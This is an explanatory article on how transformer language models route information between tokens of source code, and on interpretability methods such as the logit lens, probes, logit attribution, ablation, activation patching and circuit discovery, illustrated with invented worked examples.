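# How information flows through a transformer when it processes source code

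## How a transformer moves information between the tokens of a program

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including those that write and complete source code. It reads text as a sequence of small units called tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a program, the model repeatedly adds one token to the end of the text and runs again.

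The next token of a program often depends on earlier parts of the program. After `assert x ==`, the right continuation depends on the line that gave `x` its value, which may be forty lines up. After `print(str(1`, it depends on how many parentheses are still open. The network makes its prediction at the last token of the input, so information from earlier tokens has to reach that position first. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to trace how it gets there.

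### From text to tokens

Before the network computes anything, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts up the text. Most tokenizers get their units from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters or bytes and keeps merging the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. Frequency governs the merges, and the grammar of Python plays no part. Such a tokenizer may divide `print(str(1))` into six tokens:

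`print`  `(`  `str`  `(`  `1`  `))`

Python's lexer, the first stage in running a program, splits `print(str(1))` into seven symbols because it counts each closing parenthesis separately. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found that every tokenizer in their study has a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses and splits longer runs into several tokens. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) tests whether CodeLlama-7B, a code model with seven billion parameters, can complete `print(str(1` by producing `))` in one step.

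Tokenizers usually merge a punctuation mark in code with the characters that follow it. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this happened to 64–68% of punctuation marks in Python for six of seven tokenizers, and to 25% for Gemma's. In `def main():`, for example, `():` is one token. This matters when designing experiments, because a prompt may stop after `)` where the training text nearly always had `):` as one token. The model then tends to leave out the colon, and that omission isn't evidence of how well it understands Python.

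Names have the opposite problem, because a tokenizer can split one name into several tokens. `getUserDetails` may become `get`, `User` and `Details`, which are all words. But in *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) show that Llama-3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`. In another of their examples, adding a space changes the tokens of `.factorial` from `.factor` and `ial` to a dot and `factorial`, and a model's translation of the program into another language went from wrong to right. For the best model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, rewrites of this sort, which don't change what the program does, changed the outcome in about 6% of cases.

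### The residual stream

The network uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It keeps one vector for each position in the input and updates it at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

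A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, which work side by side, and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP. The MLP takes $h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}$ as input, so it can use the heads' output from the same layer. Expanding the equation back to the first layer shows that the vector at any position is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added there.

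An addition stays in the vector until a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Because the vector has so many dimensions, components can write different facts in different directions with little interference. The vector at one occurrence of `x` might hold the variable's name, its value and the fact that it is inside a function call.

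The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each part of a layer before that part processes it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most analyses can omit this step because, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor. But that factor depends on the whole vector, so contributions do not add up exactly as the equation suggests.

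Elhage and colleagues analyze a network that has the starting table and the final prediction step but no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. After `==`, it would predict whatever most often follows `==` in its training data, regardless of the program. To do better, the network has to move information from one position to another, which only attention heads do.

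### What one attention head computes

A head first multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices. The products are three shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long, called the query, the key and the value. To update position $i$, the head takes the query from $i$ and forms its dot product with the key from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The result is one score per position, high where query and key point the same way. After division by the square root of the vectors' length, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

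$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors and multiplies it by a fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, which restores the full length. It then adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

Queries and keys determine where the head reads. Values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate computations, and the separation has a visible cost. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on the word it copies to. In one of their small models, with a single layer of attention and no MLP, ten of the twelve heads seemed mostly to copy: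 a token that received attention raised its own probability as the next token. (They read this off a summary statistic of the matrices, which they regard as strong evidence and not as proof.)

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) examines attention heads in GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", using the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. One head fetches a value vector close to Japanese concepts from "Japan", and another contributes something close to "cities". Across that one block of heads, the logit lens probability for "Tokyo" rises from under 1% to 25%. This method identifies what a vector resembles, but testing whether the model's answer depends on that vector requires an intervention such as activation patching, where a researcher swaps the vector for one from another run.

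### Information travels one way

The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, implements it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. Training requires the mask because the network learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the position to the right.

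The vectors at `x = 7` are therefore the same whatever the programmer writes below. A later use of `x` cannot change them to mark the 7 as important, so the later position has to retrieve the value from the earlier one. Likewise, a comment can affect the vectors of a function's tokens if it is above the function, but not if it is below. The same limit applies within a name split into `sorted`, `L` and `st`. The position of `sorted` has no access to the later pieces, so the network cannot combine the whole name before the position of `st`.

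Li and colleagues compared the vector at the last token of a stretch of code before and after a rewrite that changed only the tokens, repeating the comparison at each layer of the Qwen model. The two vectors had almost no similarity at the input. For most rewrites they became similar in the middle layers, as one would expect if the early layers combine the tokens into a representation that depends less on spelling. They remained dissimilar for a few rewrites, such as adding a space inside an empty pair of parentheses. The comparison measures only similarity and does not identify which attention heads are responsible.

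Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so information can also move between tokens in several steps. One head moves it to one position, and a head in a later layer moves it from there to another.

Transformers that use the mask are called decoders, and those without it are called encoders (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The models that write code are decoders. CodeBERT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2020, is an encoder. It is trained to recover tokens blanked out of a piece of code and its English description, using the text on both sides. This makes it useful for tasks such as code search, where the whole program is available from the start. The vector at an assignment may well contain information about a use forty lines later in CodeBERT, but never in a decoder, so a finding about attention in one kind of model may not apply to the other.

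### The MLP layer and the logits

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of numbers, called neurons (typically four times as many as the vector has entries). It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation in which each neuron pairs a pattern with a vector, and the better the input matches the pattern, the more of that vector the neuron adds to the output.

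A head can only move a weighted mixture of information from other positions. An MLP layer can combine facts that have arrived at the same position into a new fact. If heads have brought "the value is 7" and "add 1" to one position, an MLP layer could in principle write "8" there. How MLP layers do this is less well understood. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work. Newer models change some details, such as sharing keys and values between several heads in Llama 3, but keep the additive design.

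After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the final position's vector enters this step, so information that is only at other positions by then can't affect the next token. This vector is the sum of what each component wrote to the final position, so apart from the last rescaling, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component.

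### A head that copies a 7

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Take the program

```python
x = 7
y = 2
assert x ==
```

and let every symbol and line break be one token. The correct next token is `7`. Suppose that a head in an earlier layer has already written "belongs to x" into the vector at the `7`, and "belongs to y" into the vector at the `2`. Now consider a head that updates the position of the later `x`, the tenth token. Its keys have two entries, one for "belongs to x" and one for "belongs to y", so the key at the `7` is (1, 0), the key at the `2` is (0, 1), and all others are (0, 0). The query at the later `x` is (5, 0), with the division by the square root already included. The value vectors also have two entries, for "seven" and "two".

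| Position | Score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7` in the first line | 5 | 0.943 | (1, 0) |
| `2` in the second line | 0 | 0.006 | (0, 1) |
| each of the other eight | 0 | 0.006 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.943, 0.006), and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream at the later `x`. That position now holds both the name `x` and a vector that almost entirely represents "seven". A head in the next layer copies this vector to the final position, `==`, one token to the right. If the last matrix multiplies both entries by 5, the logits are 4.71 for `7` and 0.03 for `2`. With no other candidates, `7` would get a probability of about 99%.

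Changing the first line to `x = 2` doesn't change the attention weights, because the keys hold only the name of the variable each value is assigned to, but the head now copies a 2.

Adding a new line `x = 5` before the `assert` makes the task harder. Two keys then match the query equally well, each gets a weight of 0.48, and the head outputs an even mix of 7 and 5. To return the latest value, a head needs information about order as well as names. Transformers include order information either in the starting vectors or in the way they compute queries and keys, but whether a given model uses it correctly has to be tested.

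The example also depends on the earlier head that labelled the `7`. Without that label, a search for `x` would find only other copies of `x`, because the `7` would be just a digit. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, rely on a similar two-step process.

### Programs supply the right answers

To study how information moves, a researcher has to know which earlier token ought to matter. Software can work this out for a program, while ordinary prose often requires human annotators, who may disagree.

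A parser turns the code into a syntax tree, in which every expression hangs under the construct that contains it, and so fixes which opening parenthesis each closing one belongs to. Data-flow analysis links each use of a variable to the assignments that could have supplied its value. The rules of scope settle which variable a name refers to in the first place:

```python
x = 7
def f(x):
    return x
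print(f(2), x)
```

The letter `x` occurs four times here and names two variables. The `x` in `return x` is the function's parameter, and its value in this call is 2. The `x` in the last line is the variable from the top, and its value is 7. A model that matched names by spelling alone could not tell them apart. Running the program gives the correct answer (`2 7`), so a researcher can change one token, run it again, and see exactly how a correct prediction would have to change.

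One difficulty is that program structures such as the syntax tree refer to the grammar's symbols, while the network works on the tokenizer's tokens. Someone has to decide which token stands for a name that was split into three pieces, or for one of two brackets that were merged into a single token. Better tokenizers have helped only a little so far. *LangMAP* (2026) measured how well token boundaries agree with the leaves of the syntax tree. Its adapted tokenizers did better in all 72 combinations of tokenizer and programming language, but the average gain was 0.027.

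The other, more serious difficulty is that the tree and the data flow are properties of the program, and a network can reach the right answer without following either. It may predict `7` because it copied the nearest digit, or because 7 is common in test code. If `assert x ==` came directly after `x = 7`, a head that always fetched the most recent digit would produce the same answer as one that tracked the variable. The worked example includes the line `y = 2` to distinguish between them.

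## Methods for reading and testing an information path

Researchers examine a transformer's activations because a correct completion does not show how the network produced it. Their methods support claims of different strength. A lens or a probe can show that a vector contains some piece of information. Direct logit attribution can show that a component's output favours one token over another. Ablation and patching test whether the model uses the information by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Measures of attention range from a record of where a head reads to an estimate of how much that reading matters.

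An invented example will serve for most of these methods. Consider two unfinished lines of Python:

```python
x+str(1
x(str(1
```

If each symbol is one token, the prompts `x+str(1` and `x(str(1` both have five tokens and differ only in the second. After `x+str(1`, the right token is `)`, and the token `))` would be a syntax error. After `x(str(1`, two parentheses are open, and code often closes both at once with `))`. The quantity to explain is the logit difference, which is the logit of `)` minus the logit of `))`. Suppose it is 2.0 for `x+str(1` and −1.0 for `x(str(1`. Softmax turns logit differences into probability ratios, so a difference of 2.0 makes `)` about 7.4 times as probable as `))`.

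The model has a single layer, with two attention heads, A and B, and an MLP. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the 2.0 is the sum of what each part wrote to the final position:

$$\underbrace{0.2}_{\text{starting vector}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{head A}} - \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{head B}} + \underbrace{0.9}_{\text{MLP}} = 2.0$$

### Reading a vector as a prediction

To the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the logit lens applies the final rescaling and then the matrix that produces the logits, written $W_U$:

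$$\text{LogitLens}(h_i^{l}) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l})\, W_U$$

Doing this at every layer gives a series of provisional predictions. In the example, the lens gives a logit difference of 0.2 for the starting vector, 1.1 after the heads and 2.0 after the MLP. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the predictions in GPT-2 move fairly steadily towards the final answer.

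The lens works less well on some other models, because nothing in training forces the middle layers to store information in the format that the last step uses. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. A lens that returns `x` at the position of an `x` may therefore only be repeating the input. They also compared the lens's average predictions over many texts with the model's own. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By comparison, the divergence between two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

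Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the format of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Each layer gets its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. As a causal check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that influenced the lens most and removed them from the model's own vectors. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

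Even a better translation cannot reveal information that has no token. A vector may record that two parentheses are open without resembling `))` or any other item in the vocabulary, and both lenses will miss it. The lens's top-ranked token can also differ from the vector's effect on the model's answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for such experiments and shows one on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the word "Tower", the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that vector into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

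Barez and colleagues treat the decoded tokens as information that can be recovered from the vector but that the model may not use. With similar caution, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded.

### Training a probe for one property

A probe can find information that has no token of its own, provided the researcher decides in advance what to look for. To test whether a vector records the number of open parentheses, the researcher collects vectors from many programs, gets the correct count for each from a parser, and trains a small classifier on some of them. For a choice between one and two, a linear probe computes

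$$P(\text{two open}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_i^{l} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. The researcher then measures accuracy on programs that the probe has not seen.

A probe may be accurate for the wrong reason. If the programs with two open parentheses are longer, the probe can succeed by detecting length. A powerful probe may also work out the answer from scattered clues that the network never combines. Balancing the programs by length helps with the first problem. Ferrando and colleagues describe control tasks for the second, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomised labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity.

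Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the vectors correlate with the labels. The vectors may encode the count without it affecting the model's prediction of the next token. One can test this by removing the vector's component along $w$ and rerunning the remaining layers. If the model still predicts `)` or `))` correctly, the prediction probably did not depend on the information the probe found along $w$.

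### Attributing the logits directly

The four numbers in the example come from direct logit attribution. Let $f^c$ be the vector that component $c$ writes to the final position, and let $W_U[t]$ be the column of the last matrix that produces the logit of token $t$. The component's contribution to the difference between the correct token $t$ and the wrong token $u$ is

$$\text{DLA}_c = f^c \cdot \big(W_U[t] - W_U[u]\big)$$

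Head A's 1.5 means its vector points towards `)` and away from `))`. A head's output is a sum over the positions it read, so we can divide the 1.5 further by position. For example, 1.3 might come from the `+` and 0.2 from everything else. The method therefore helps trace a path backwards, since it identifies both the last component on the path and the tokens that component copied from.

The calculation assumes that whatever a component writes remains in the residual stream to the end. This is false for one head in the first layer of gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. The head's output remains in the residual stream through the second layer, but six heads in the third layer then write almost exactly the opposite vector. Across 300 texts, their combined output cancelled a median of about 90% of what the first-layer head had written.

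Direct attribution doesn't account for later heads cancelling an early head's output. After `class MyClass:` and an indented `def`, gelu-4l's logit for `__` is 3.02 higher than its logit for `get`, and direct attribution credits the early head with a significant share of that difference. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text doesn't change its score, so the score can't reflect information the head took from this program. The later heads receive scores of the opposite sign. The scores for the part of their output that depends on the early head had a correlation of −0.72 with the early head's scores.

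A large score for an early component is therefore a reason to trace the direction it writes through the later layers, or to patch its input and see whether the score changes. Direct attribution can also understate a component's importance. A component that writes nothing towards either token will score close to zero, but it may still supply information that an MLP uses.

### Attention weights and the vectors behind them

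Attention weights are the easiest thing to inspect in a transformer, because the network computes them anyway. But how much a head gets from a position also depends on the value vector there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the complete contribution from position $j$:

$$\big\lVert A_{ij}\, v_j W_O \big\rVert$$

They applied this to BERT, an encoder, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Its attention heads put very large weights on full stops, commas and the special token that separates two passages. The vectors from those positions were short, so they added little to the heads' output. For the separator token, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. When a head finds no relevant information, it seems to put its weight on a position that will add almost nothing to its output.

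Code is full of punctuation, and an attention heat map with dark columns at the brackets may only show high weights on short vectors, which add little to the output. Scaling each weight by the length of the vector it multiplies corrects for this but ignores the vector's direction. A long vector may leave the logits for `)` and `))` unchanged, or change both equally, and in either case it doesn't help the model choose between them.

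Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, score each attention link by its effect on the output instead. Let $A$ be the attention weights of one layer, $A_h$ those of head $h$, and $F(A)$ the output of interest, such as the probability of the correct answer. Then

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\frac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

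where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In practice, one scales all the attention weights in the layer down towards zero and raises them in $m = 20$ equal steps. At each step, a gradient gives the change in output for a tiny change in each weight. The score of a link is the average of its gradients times its actual weight. If the average is 2 and the weight is 0.9, the link scores 1.8.

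The gradient at the full attention weights alone can understate a link's importance. Once the correct token has a probability of 99%, strengthening a link slightly barely raises that probability, even if the link was responsible for most of the rise. Averaging the gradient as the weights increase from zero to their full values captures this earlier contribution. It also gives the scores a property called completeness, which means that the scores within a layer add up to the difference between the output with normal attention and the output with none.

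In BERT models trained for classification, Hao and colleagues found that links to the separator token had large attention weights but small attribution scores. To test the scores, they removed the two highest-scoring heads from every layer. Accuracy fell drastically, much more than when they chose heads by average attention weight. With only the highest-scoring 10% of heads left, accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another was about 60%, compared with about 40% for heads chosen by another gradient method.

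However, the calculation starts from zero attention, which a real model never has because softmax weights always sum to one. The model's behaviour at that point may therefore tell us little about its behaviour on actual code. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises the related objection that setting the attention in question to zero does not give a neutral reference point, because other heads and the residual stream still affect the output. Information flow routes avoid the problem by scoring links within one ordinary run. Otherwise, the remedy is to use attribution to choose promising links and then intervene on them.

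### Removing a component

Ablation overwrites the output of a component and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If $F(x)$ is the logit difference for prompt $x$, the effect of component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = F(x) - F(x \mid f^c \leftarrow \tilde h)$$

with $\tilde h = 0$ for zero ablation and $\tilde h$ equal to the component's average output over a dataset for mean ablation. Setting head A to zero in the example takes away its direct 1.5 and also changes the input of the MLP, so the full effect may be larger or smaller than 1.5.

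Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which can remove a constant that the component normally writes and later layers depend on. Mean ablation preserves that constant. Both methods can still create vectors that never occur in ordinary use, and a drop in performance then shows only that something went wrong. Ablation also doesn't separate general context from the specific information being traced, so removing a head that signals "this is Python" may hurt the prediction of `)` as much as removing one that tracks the parentheses.

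Ablation can understate a head's contribution because the rest of the network may compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disabled and then replace part of its contribution. In one study, the rest of the network made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 1.5 would produce a drop of only 0.45. To look for compensation, researchers can repeat direct attribution in the ablated run to see which heads' contributions have grown, and then ablate those heads together.

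### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network produced for a similar prompt. This is more specific than ablation, because whatever the two prompts have in common stays as it was. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, `x+str(1`, and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, `x(str(1`, and record the output.
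3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace head A's output at the final position with the one saved from the clean run.

The invented model might give these contributions to the logit difference:

| Contribution | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with head A patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| MLP | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
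| **Logit difference** | **2.0** | **−1.0** | **0.8** |

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.8 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 60\%$$

The patch restores 1.8, of which 1.4 is head A's direct contribution and 0.4 comes from the MLP, which reads head A's output. The missing 1.2 must come from head B, the only other input to the MLP that differs between the runs. Head B contributes −0.6 directly in both runs, so it would count as a mild obstacle to `)` under direct attribution, but the MLP also depends on something head B writes. Patching both heads would bring the MLP's contribution back to 0.9 and the total to 2.0.

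Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose an MLP favours `)` only when two heads both deliver their information. Denoising one head doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, while noising either head breaks it. If either head is enough by itself, denoising one restores the behaviour, and noising one has no effect because the other still works. Running the experiment in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

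"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Restoring the whole vector at the final position after the last layer always gives 100% recovery, because that vector already includes the effects of every earlier component on the prediction. Such a result shows where the information is at that point, but not how it got there. Researchers therefore usually sweep over layers and positions to see where the information moves before patching individual heads.

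A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. `x+str(1` and `x(str(1` differ in one token, which changes both the number of open parentheses and whether `x` names a function. If the corrupted prompt were `print(str(1`, the name would also change, and a head that only responds to `print` might look like part of a parenthesis counter. A second pair of prompts that changes the name but keeps the number of open parentheses the same would reveal that the head responds to the name. Patching can't detect a component that both prompts use in the same way, however important it is.

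The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. In the example, with `)` and `))` as the only candidates, the probability of `)` is 27% in the corrupted run, 69% in the patched run and 88% in the clean run. The recovery is 69% instead of 60% when measured by probability. It is 100% when measured by whether the model's top choice is correct, although the MLP has regained only a quarter of its contribution.

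Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits, whereas a contribution's effect on the probability depends on the other contributions. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. But the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that damaged the model so badly that it could no longer distinguish `)` from `))` would move the difference from −1.0 to 0, which counts as a 33% recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the logit for `)` rose or the logit for `))` only fell.

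### Patching one path at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to a chosen route, so it can separate head A's direct effect on the final sum from its effect through the MLP. If only the final sum receives head A's clean output, while the MLP still receives the corrupted version, the logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0.4, so the direct path contributes 1.4. If only the MLP receives the clean output, the logit difference rises to −0.6, so the path through the MLP contributes 0.4.

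*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, patches paths between attention heads. To test whether head $h$ directly affects a later component $r$, it replaces the output of $h$ with the output from a corrupted prompt and freezes all other heads at their clean values, while the MLPs run normally. It saves the value that $r$ receives in this run, inserts that value into a fresh clean run, and measures the change in logit difference. Freezing the other heads blocks every route from $h$ to $r$ that passes through one of them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the procedure into a method for stating and testing which paths matter for a behaviour.

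A model with thousands of heads and MLPs has an enormous number of possible paths, so attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version that scores every edge, meaning a direct connection between two components, from two forward runs and one backward run. The scores are approximate and can miss edges that matter, so the strongest candidates still need actual patching. Attribution graphs apply a similar method to learned features instead of whole heads.

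### Heads that attend to the right token

A head that attends from the final position to the relevant assignment appears to carry the variable's value. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested this kind of inference on four tasks in three models, each using about one billion parameters per token. One task resembles variable tracking in code. The model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence with the home city of one of them, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in".

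For each model, Xu selected five heads by their attention from the last position to the correct city, then replaced their outputs with averages. A second group consisted of heads that attend mainly to the previous token. As a control, Xu ablated five random heads from the same layers as the city heads. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | City heads | Previous-token heads | Random heads |
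|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37.4 | −5.8 | −7.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −26.6 | −32.0 | +6.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9.2 | −37.6 | about −6 |

Removing the five heads that looked right made Pythia much better at the task, and removing any one of them alone helped by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, as attention heads often do, and only secondarily to the cities. Pythia was poor at the task to begin with, so these were not misleading heads attached to a working mechanism. The OLMoE result is harder to dismiss because that model answered 91% of prompts correctly, yet its city heads mattered little more than random ones.

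In Pythia, excluding heads that favour the first token left a group whose removal did lower performance, by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it discarded the heads that mattered and left a group whose removal had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating every selected head individually and comparing groups with random heads from the same layers. Random controls also have limits, because removing almost any five heads from the first layer can severely impair a model. In another task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing the selected heads from OLMo lowered performance by 81 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 58.

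In a task about which of two people receives an object, ablating one group of heads in OLMoE left accuracy practically unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy alone would have hidden this effect, because the same name usually still had the higher logit.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers often combine the components and connections that pass their tests into a circuit, and algorithms can automate the search. One algorithm, ACDC, tries removing each connection in turn and drops those whose removal hardly changes the output. The resulting circuit may not be the only way to describe how the model performs the task, and two different circuits may describe the same mechanism.

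Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each of these in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed visibly between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one band also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

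Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits that did the same job. This suggests the algorithm picks one of several workable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue. The tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The obvious precautions are scoring circuits with only the selected connections, repeating the search several times, and testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

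A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored circuits on the same scale as the recovery fraction, where the full model scores 1 and a model with everything corrupted scores 0. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found with arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found with the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's good scores could not have told that it combined two largely separate mechanisms.

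A circuit may also fail to transfer between variants of what a researcher regards as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found with one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first box in a list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs from the sequence-copying task, which agrees with the result of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

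A circuit found with `x = 7` on the first line may not explain how the model finds a variable defined eight assignments later. Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking whether a circuit from one group works on the others.

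## Attention maps compared with the structure of programs

An attention map is a grid of one head's weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. A syntax tree also links tokens, so researchers can count how often the map and the tree link the same ones. In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) did this for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related encoder whose training also uses data flow. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with the tree, especially in the deeper layers. Later studies found that the result depends heavily on how one scores the agreement.

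### Counting the links that match

Two tokens count as related if they have the same parent node in the syntax tree. In `if x is None:`, the tokens `if` and `:` belong to the if-statement, while `x`, `is` and `None` belong to the comparison inside it. Wan and colleagues exclude pairs of adjacent tokens, because an attention head could find those by position alone. That leaves two related pairs, `if` with `:` and `x` with `None`.

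For each head, they take the links whose weight exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and compute the share that join related tokens:

$$p = \frac{\text{links with } A_{ij} > \theta \text{ between related tokens}}{\text{all links with } A_{ij} > \theta}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is 0.3. Suppose a head gives the link from `:` to `if` a weight of 0.6, the link from `None` to `x` 0.35, and the link from `is` to `if` 0.4, with no other weights above 0.3. Two of these three links join related tokens, so the head scores 67%.

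Wan and colleagues applied this to 5,000 pieces of code and ignored heads with fewer than 100 links above the threshold. The best head scored 67.25% in CodeBERT (layer 11) and 59% in GraphCodeBERT (layer 12). They also measured how much a head's attention weights at fixed positions change from one program to the next. The layer 11 head's weights changed a lot, which suggests that it responds to the tokens themselves.

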